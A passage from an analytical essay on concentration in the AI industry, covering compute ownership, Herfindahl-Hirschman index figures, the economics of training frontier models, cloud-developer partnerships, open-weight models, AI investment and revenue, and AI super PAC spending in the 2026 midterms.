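The top developers' share of compute is growing quickly, though. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added that year, and he expects them to take 40–50% in 2027 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). Because newer chips do much more computation per watt, he thinks the two companies could control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028.

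Patel himself had doubts about this. The two would probably have to pay at least $25 million a year per megawatt, compared with $10–15 million now, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much capacity. He also noted that the two were holding back their best models, which limits what they can earn and so what they can bid.

If Patel is roughly right, the critics will need to revise their view. Hyperscalers would still own most of the buildings and chips, but two companies renting from them would decide how most of the chips were used.

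### What a standard measure of concentration shows

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 40% adds four times as much to the index as four companies with 10% each. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated".

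For ownership of compute, Google's 25% share contributes 625 to the score. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them. An equal split of 11.5% each would add the least, 529, for a total of about 1,150. A more realistic split, such as 18, 12, 11 and 5, would bring the total to about 1,240. The remaining 29% is spread among many owners and adds little, so the score is well under 1,800 either way.

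Chips look very different:

| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% (Epoch AI) | At least 8,100 |
| Designing AI chips, late 2025 | Nvidia, 65.5% (Voronoi) | About 4,800 |
| Owning AI compute, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% (Epoch AI) | About 1,150–1,240 |

A defender of the industry could reasonably point to the last row. By the usual standard, ownership of compute is moderately concentrated, and plenty of ordinary markets are worse. Google could even buy one of the other four, at 11.5%, and the index would rise by only 575, to about 1,730. (The guidelines would still treat that merger as presumptively illegal, because they have a separate test for merged companies with more than 30% of a market.)

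But the index is for markets, and the world's stock of AI chips isn't really a market. Meta has no cloud business, so it doesn't offer its chips to other developers, and Google uses about half of its AI compute outside its cloud division. A developer who wants to rent 100,000 chips has far fewer suppliers to choose from than you would expect from the ownership figures.

The size of each holding also matters, because a thousand companies with a thousand chips each would lower the index, but none could train a frontier model alone. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

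The calculation also assumes that the companies are independent rivals, but many of them have business ties. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, own shares in it and build models that compete with its own. SpaceXAI makes its own chatbot, Grok, but agreed this year to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, its first giant data centre. The index also covers one step at a time, so it doesn't capture the advantage of a company like Google, which designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, trains frontier models and puts them in its own products.

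The owners' power also has limits. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic now also rents computing capacity from CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. An owner that pressed either company too hard could lose one of the industry's largest customers. I think the index probably understates how much control the few owners have as a group, but their customers' bargaining power makes it hard to argue that any one hyperscaler could dictate terms.

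### Models and the products people use

According to Epoch AI's directory of companies, a "handful" build the most powerful systems, and nobody seriously disputes this. The five in the table above probably have the most compute, but not necessarily the best models.

The United States and China account for almost all of the compute used to train notable AI models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. That share depends on which models the underlying database includes, and it doesn't measure which ones people use. China is far behind commercially, with its six leading AI companies earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

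A company with the best model may not keep its lead for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind in mid-2026. The lead is still worth a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89% of AI startup revenues, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, but that figure leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because they aren't startups. Revenue is also a poor measure of free chatbot use.

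Market shares for chatbots are hard to interpret because people increasingly use AI models inside other products. Someone who reads the AI summary at the top of Google's search results may not think of that as using a chatbot. OpenAI has around a billion users, but Google can reach people through its search engine and, under a deal announced in January 2026, through Siri on Apple's devices. Products from different companies can also run on the same model.

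### Research has moved into companies

Universities used to build many of the most important AI systems. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, documents their decline. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average company model was 29 times the size of the average university model. The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

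Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, shows the trend continuing. According to its 2025 edition, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. The jump is probably partly due to which models the compilers counted as notable. Still, both sources show the same trend, and a university would need more compute to train a frontier model today than almost any public research budget could buy.

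Universities still produce more of the most-cited papers than companies do, according to the same edition of the AI Index. But they have mostly lost the ability to build the largest systems, and therefore to study them without a company's permission. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper was about this kind of permission.

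## Why do so few firms build the strongest models?

Training a strong model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Vipra and Korinek (2023) started from this point in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, their analysis of the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own uses. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer could serve everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected fierce competition among models a step or two behind.

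### Spreading the cost of training

Their argument comes down to a short formula:

average cost = F/Q + c

F is the fixed cost of training the model, Q is the number of queries the model answers, and c is the cost of answering one more. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer uses half a cent of computing power.

| Queries answered | Training cost per query | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|
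| 10 billion | 10 cents | 10.5 cents |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 1.5 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cents | 0.6 cents |

The company with a trillion queries could charge a tenth of what its smallest rival needs to break even and still make money. Even if better engineering cut the rival's cost of producing answers to zero, it would still need 10 cents a query to pay for the training.

Scale matters less when each answer is expensive. An AI agent that works on a programming task for hours might use $5 of computing power. If two companies each have $1 billion in fixed costs, the one with a billion such tasks pays $6 for each and the one with ten billion pays $5.10.

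F depends on which costs are included. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. But that figure covers only the run itself, and includes the cost of the chips only for the share of their working life that the run used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. If the same ratio held for a $1 billion run, F would be nearer $10 billion and every training cost in the table would be ten times higher. This somewhat overstates the cost of any single model, because later models reuse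 the research.

The formula also leaves out the need to replace models, which go out of date within months. If a company answers a trillion queries a year and replaces its model every three months, it uses each model for only 250 billion queries, so training adds 0.4 cents to a query instead of 0.1. Rapid progress hurts small companies most, since training would add 40 cents to a query for a company with 10 billion queries a year.

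Any given level of ability quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, an answer that costs 10 cents today will cost about 1 cent in a year, so companies can't charge much for last year's level of performance. But staying in front keeps getting more expensive, because the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

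Several firms still compete to build the strongest models, although natural monopoly, taken literally, should have produced one winner. OpenAI was the clear market leader when Vipra and Korinek wrote, and Anthropic and Google have since caught up. One likely reason is that no firm has enough chips to serve the whole market. Anthropic has told investors that demand for advanced AI will probably exceed supply and that compute will be the main limit, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story. When the leader runs short of compute, its customers go to a rival. Investors have also been willing to pay the fixed cost, F, for several firms.

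### Chips, researchers and data

A newcomer with plenty of money would still have to find chips and electricity. Epoch AI puts the cost of the data centre that Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. It can draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

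Suppliers also give better terms to customers who can commit to buying more. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in that quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its commitments now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A start-up couldn't credibly sign contracts on that scale, so it would probably have to pay the short-term price for all its compute.

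Very few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them already work for the companies a newcomer would compete against. Vipra and Korinek point out that it takes years to train more such people, so in the short run extra demand mostly raises salaries. Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it studied.

But researchers can also take their knowledge elsewhere. Engineers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI was the first to build a large business on it, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or design, and Google did not disclose those details for its rival model, PaLM 2. This makes it harder to learn the methods without hiring someone who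 already knows them.

Data is a weaker barrier in one respect, because much of the text developers use is on the public internet. But newcomers lack private data, such as documents and search histories, and records of how people use a chatbot. Developers improve a model after its first round of training by having people rank its answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. A company with a billion users gets similar information whenever someone rephrases a question or rejects a suggested line of code. Vipra and Korinek thought this advantage was minor compared with the economies of scale. It may well be larger now that agents carry out whole tasks and either succeed or fail, but there is little public evidence on its size.

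They also foresaw an advantage that hardly existed in 2023. If models could help to improve themselves, they wrote, progress would be rapid and only companies making even larger investments would keep a lasting lead. Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Eight days later it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. A company with the best model can use it to build the next one before anybody else has access, while its competitors have to rely on models already on sale.

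### Deals that send the money back

A new product also needs customers, and the cloud companies already have them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a service that lets business customers choose among AI models on the servers they already rent. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, got the models for its voice assistant through Amazon's service. A developer whose model is offered this way reaches customers who have already signed a contract with the cloud company and checked its security. Vipra and Korinek add that companies can bundle models with servers or software, so that a new entrant has to offer the whole package.

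The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied how the cloud companies use this position. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. In each partnership, the cloud company invested in the developer, which agreed to spend a large part of the money on that company's servers. FTC staff called this "circular spending".

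Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which has to spend $700 million of it on the company's servers. If those servers cost $400 million to provide, the cloud company makes $300 million on the sale, which reduces the net cost of its stake to $700 million. It also reports $700 million of extra cloud revenue. According to public figures collected by FTC staff, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

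One of the cloud companies noted in an internal document that its risk was limited, because it could resell any servers it built for its partner or use them itself. The deals also brought other benefits:

- Some cloud companies received a share of the developer's revenue.
- At least one deal effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it appeared on its partner's cloud.
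- At least one cloud company could see the developer's confidential financial information.
- Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure the industry would need.
- At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's.

The developers got technical help and discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise. A competitor without such a partner would have paid more for the same training run. FTC staff also worried that the deals might make it harder for developers to change suppliers and lead cloud companies to limit other developers' access to compute.

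FTC staff examined only three partnerships, using documents that ended in September 2024, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Two FTC commissioners also dissented from part of the decision to release the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Since then the sums have grown far beyond the original investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic must spend, whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic falls short with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The commitments average about $34 billion a year, far too much to be the clouds' own investments coming back to them. The clouds now earn this money mostly as ordinary suppliers,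 although Amazon and Google also stood to gain the most from Anthropic's share sale, according to Fortune (2026).

Chip companies have started making similar deals. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity that the two companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion.

A company can invest in a developer without controlling it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust will elect a majority of the board. Any influence the cloud providers have comes from contracts and from Anthropic's dependence on their servers, which Anthropic lists as a risk.

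Deals between AI startups and large technology companies also made competition possible. Without Microsoft's money and servers, OpenAI might never have challenged Google, and Google might now be the only company with a frontier model. Critics are right that these deals tie the strongest newcomers to established companies, but without them there might have been fewer newcomers.

### What makes it easier to catch up

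The same research costs that protect the leaders also help the companies behind them. If most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that already knows can skip much of it. Epoch AI argues that a competitor that learns from the frontier could reproduce the results of OpenAI's research for a fraction of the original cost.

The number of companies able to train large models is growing too. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest in 2030 would be more than two thousand times the size of Grok-3's. Few people expect that pace to last that long, but even with much slower growth, most of those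 200 models would have far smaller training runs than the largest.

A follower can also learn from a stronger model through a technique called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains a cheaper model to give similar ones, which saves much of the work of collecting good examples. Stanford researchers used distillation in 2023 to make Alpaca, an early open model. But the leading companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models, although this is hard to enforce. Outsiders also can't distil a model that a company hasn't released, which matters more now that the leaders hold back their best ones.

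Open-weight models are the most visible counterweight to this concentration. In October 2026, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another 2026 open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

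On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much to run, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If an attempt costs $1 with Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with Ergo, each success costs about $1.18 with Opus 5.5 and 15 cents with Ergo. Ergo would be the better buy for work where a failure is obvious and harmless. But it fails more than twice as often, so it would be a poor buy if someone had to spend an hour finding each mistake.

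In the middle of the year, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That still seems a reasonable figure, though it compares only publicly available models. Ergo's 20-point deficit overstates the gap because Kimi is stronger than Ergo, but it also understates the gap because Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's best model.

### Do open models reduce concentration?

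The best-known argument that open models don't change this comes from three critics of the industry. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) complained in *Open (For Business)* that companies use "open" in confusing ways, often as marketing. *Nature* published their revised argument in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Meredith Whittaker heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute.

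These critics accept that open models have real advantages, because outsiders can examine them, reuse them and build on them. But an AI system also needs data, human labour, software for building models and computing power to train and run them, and a few large companies still dominate several of these. A company that gives away a model can also benefit from outsiders' unpaid work on it. The critics therefore argue that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power, and that talk of openness can even help large companies, for example by persuading governments to regulate them less.

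Part of the argument is about what counts as open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain that it requires the code, the parameters and information about the training data, all on terms that let people use, study, change and share the system. Releasing only the parameters doesn't meet that standard.

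Amazon gives away its Ergo model and rents out the servers on which many customers will run it, so it can profit from Ergo without charging for it. Vipra and Korinek had already described this strategy, in which a company opens up one product to sell something that goes with it.

Mistral's Large 4 fits it less well, since Mistral is not a cloud giant. But a trillion-parameter model is hard to run at home. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so they need at least 13 chips, or seven if the parameters are compressed to half a byte each. Most users will therefore rent computing power, and the big cloud companies host open-weight models as well as closed ones.

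Kimi is the hardest case for Widder and colleagues' argument. American hyperscalers did not build it, and it is good enough to replace a closed American model for a good deal of work. Any company with suitable servers can host it, so hosts have to compete on price. If Moonshot stopped releasing models, everyone who had downloaded this one could keep it.

Their central claim still holds, mainly because it is modest. Open models don't make chips easier to get, but they weaken a company's power over its customers, who can leave if it raises prices or changes its model in ways they dislike. This protection depends on companies publishing new models, since a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its strongest models to itself. Vipra and Korinek thought Meta had opened its models because it was behind and wanted to lead the open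 part of the market. A company with those motives may stop publishing its models once it catches up.

### The case for having only a few

Some people think it is better to have few frontier developers than many, and their reasons deserve more attention than critics usually give them.

The simplest reason is cost. If five companies each spend $10 billion to build roughly equivalent models, a single producer could in principle save $40 billion and the electricity used to build the other four. But a monopolist would have little reason to pass the savings on. Vipra and Korinek expect monopoly to have its usual effects of higher prices, less supply and more inequality.

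A few companies may also be easier to hold accountable. A regulator can send inspectors to five companies, and it will usually know whom to ask if something goes badly wrong. Misuse may also be easier to control, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and switch the model off. The company can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards that came with them.

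Vipra and Korinek also argue that companies that fear being overtaken may release products too early and spend too little on safety. They say a company with little competition can wait, and that it would itself bear more of the harm from an accident because its products are so widely used.

The present market has a few companies competing very hard, so it has much of the harm of concentration without easing the pressure to compete. Anthropic is a good example because it advertises its concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its business will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Cutting the number of rivals from five to three probably wouldn't do much to change this, but an enforceable agreement among them might.

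Concentration also brings risks. If hospitals, banks and governments all depend on the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once. A few rich companies may also end up writing the rules meant to restrain them, partly because regulators have to rely on those companies for information.

If open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, keeping a model closed limits misuse of its abilities for about four months. That delay could be extremely useful if companies spend it repairing software the model can attack, but it is much less useful against dangers that nobody can fix in that time. Defenders of concentration can reply that governments should also restrict the most dangerous open releases, but they would then have to persuade China to do the same.

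Vipra and Korinek would accept that only a few producers will lead and regulate them somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access. They would also stop those producers from using their position to take over the markets for products built on their models. This would address more of the critics' complaint than trusting the companies, but a model that its maker hasn't released is much harder to inspect than electricity.

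## Is investment in generative AI driven by money and power?

Investors have funded several frontier developers at once, and critics doubt that public demand is the reason. Three works present the critics' argument at length.

David Gray Widder, who also co-wrote the critique of "open" AI, and Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, wrote the 2024 essay *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*. They describe how companies present a technology as inevitable so that customers will build it into their work early. Once an office is organized around a product, the product is hard to remove, so even a poor one can stay. IBM did something similar when it redesigned its customers' offices to suit its computers. Widder and Hicks even wonder whether the hype was "always meant to fail", with its promoters taking their profits and leaving everyone dependent on cloud companies.

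In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute calls AI a bubble, with very high valuations and no consistent revenue. It argues that the large technology companies gain from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints, and that they try to reduce their risks with government subsidies and steady public contracts. The institute wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

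The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. In Hao's account, they take resources that don't belong to them, such as artists' work, rely on badly paid labour, and justify this with a civilising mission. Hao thinks OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity may have begun as sincere idealism, but argues that it became a very effective way to attract talent and money and dismiss opposition.

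Put together, these works make roughly this argument:

1. Companies spend far more on generative AI than customers pay for it.
2. They do so to control the market, or to stop a rival from controlling it.
3. Political influence protects them from governments that might get in the way.
4. Therefore, what the public needs does not set the direction of the technology.

### Do companies spend more than customers pay?

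By Fitzgerald's (2026) count in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and, according to their own accounts, a little over $400 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

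OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or 13 cents for every dollar of the four companies' $210 billion in capital spending. This comparison is unfair to the industry because some of that spending went on warehouses or on chips that choose adverts, and Google and Microsoft also sell AI services of their own. Data centres operate for years, so one quarter's sales don't need to cover their cost.

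A better comparison uses the yearly cost of replacing what wears out. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty. If the buildings last 20 years on average and the other three companies have the same mix, each $100 of spending costs 65/6 + 35/20, or about $12.60, a year. The roughly $730 billion planned for 2026 would therefore cost $92 billion a year. Including spending from 2024 and 2025, and a trillion dollars for 2027, brings the total to about $300 billion a year, before electricity, staff or any return for shareholders.

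OpenAI and Anthropic's sales were running at about $108 billion a year in the third quarter. Their combined revenue had grown 47% from the second quarter, and three more quarters of such growth would take them past $300 billion. They may well fall short. Anthropic's growth had been above 140% in the previous quarter, and Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly moved in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The spending is a very large bet, but the revenue needed to justify it is no longer absurdly far away.

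The companies' older businesses have paid for most of their AI investment so far. Free cash flow, the money left from running a business after capital spending, totalled $62 billion at the four companies over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. This reliance on older businesses supports the critics in one respect, because a company with a dominant search engine or shop can fund AI for years without asking whether AI customers would pay for it.

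### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two largest independent developers are in very different positions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.1 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
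| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.9 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from the filing that Rijo describes. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from people who spoke to reporters after a call with investors, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Wall Street Journal judged that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

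OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. Even by the adjusted figure, it spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

The revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies' customers pay for its models, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This probably explains why OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than investors had heard a month before. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people took the lower figure as an admission of weakness, but Axios reported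 that the earlier figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same 40% difference applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence against the first premise. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote, "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations that year (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It made a loss in the third quarter, but would have made about $1.4 billion without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a scheme that matches donations.

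Anthropic's filing also shows a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, almost entirely because of an accounting effect. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent over the same six months. It also reports that Anthropic earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in late 2025, and more than $2 by the second quarter of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion in compute costs, the figure for the third quarter was probably closer to $1.70.

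Customers seem to want what Anthropic sells. The number paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in one year, and customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Hype alone is unlikely to explain these figures, because companies that found the product useless would have cut their spending.

About 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic contracts that Tully examined is non-cancellable, so the company will have to pay some $441 billion whether or not it needs the capacity.

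### When suppliers fund their customers

Critics also say that much of the revenue is the industry's own money circulating among its companies. Examples include the cloud partnerships and chip companies' deals with developers. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI built data centres using Nvidia's chips, though the plan later shrank. A month later AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises.

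In such a deal, the developer gets chips that it couldn't otherwise afford, and the supplier gets a sale and a chance to share in the developer's success. If the developer eventually earns enough from its own customers, both are better off. These deals can also go wrong, as they did for the telecoms equipment maker Lucent. Around 2000, it lent young telephone companies the money to buy its equipment. Many of them failed, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

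These deals make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier reports sales that its own investment paid for. Analysts can check for this by tracing whether the money originally came from outside the deals.

Anthropic passes this check fairly well. Mowshowitz calculates from its filing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, while Tully puts its cash at $122 billion. It has therefore used only $10 billion to $19 billion of investors' money in its whole history, and customers have paid for nearly everything else. Some of those customers are startups spending venture capital, so investors may indirectly fund more of Anthropic's spending than these figures show, but there is no sign that these startups account for most of its revenue.

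OpenAI does less well on this test, since investors covered more than half its costs in the third quarter. The cloud companies' growth is the hardest to judge. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter and that Google's cloud sales rose 103% in a year. Part of Google's growth comes from Anthropic, in which Google is a large investor.

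### Do they spend because they are afraid of losing?

There is good evidence that fear of rivals started some of this spending. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in AI. The US government's antitrust case against Google later made the email public. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the month after Scott sent it. ChatGPT came out more than three years later, so Microsoft can't have been responding to people who wanted chatbots.

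Marcus Hutchins argues that each tech giant can survive wasting $100 billion but not being left behind. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a company worth $2 trillion sees a 10% chance that a rival with better AI will destroy half its value. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. If building its own AI would remove that danger, it should be willing to spend up to $100 billion even if the AI never earns anything.

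However, a rival's AI is a danger only if it would win customers. A search company has nothing to fear from chatbots that nobody wants to use. So a company that spends out of fear is still forecasting demand, even though it is worried about losing customers rather than trying to gain new ones. The exception is a market where companies win by being the default option or by selling to employers who decide for their staff, and critics believe that AI is increasingly this kind of market.

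The claim that Big Tech will win whatever happens was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. A company that pays for data centres out of spare profits can absorb a failure. But Google has now committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and most of what it is buying wears out in about six years. If demand collapsed, the hyperscalers would have empty buildings, ageing chips and developers who couldn't pay for the capacity they had reserved.

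Executives talk to investors mostly about customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the opportunity "once in a lifetime" in October and said that the company could fund its plan. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it announces its results, and Amazon and Google both scored zero. These scores are weak evidence, since executives would not tell shareholders that they were spending company money to gain power. But shareholders can check some of the claims about customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) concluded from the October results that demand for AI was strong and that spending on it was "monstrous".

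Greed is easier to show than a desire for power. The AI Now Institute noted that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in early 2025. By November 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). New investment explains part of the increase, but early shareholders must have made many times their money, and they can keep it even if Anthropic never earns a steady profit. Anil Dash made this point when he compared AI to Uber. OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion despite its losses, fits his comparison better than Anthropic.

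### Money in politics

Lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta disclosed more than $24 million in 2024, though much of that was unrelated to AI.

Election spending is much larger, and most of it goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry has funded groups on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, the largest network, opposes strict rules, and much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Public First supports stronger rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its network.

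Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for The Intercept, tracked both networks' spending. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. Bores lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

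Leading the Future then became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left across its network. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules.

According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together. They spent $250 million, and their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next day. In those twelve races, they put $74.7 million into losing campaigns and $28.3 million into winning ones.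 The AI groups' record alone could be better or worse.

The crypto and AI groups that donated in the midterms say they did not lose, and in a sense they are right. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that they won the races their candidates were already certain to win. Donations in safe seats can't change who gets elected, but they might make the winner more willing to talk to the donors.

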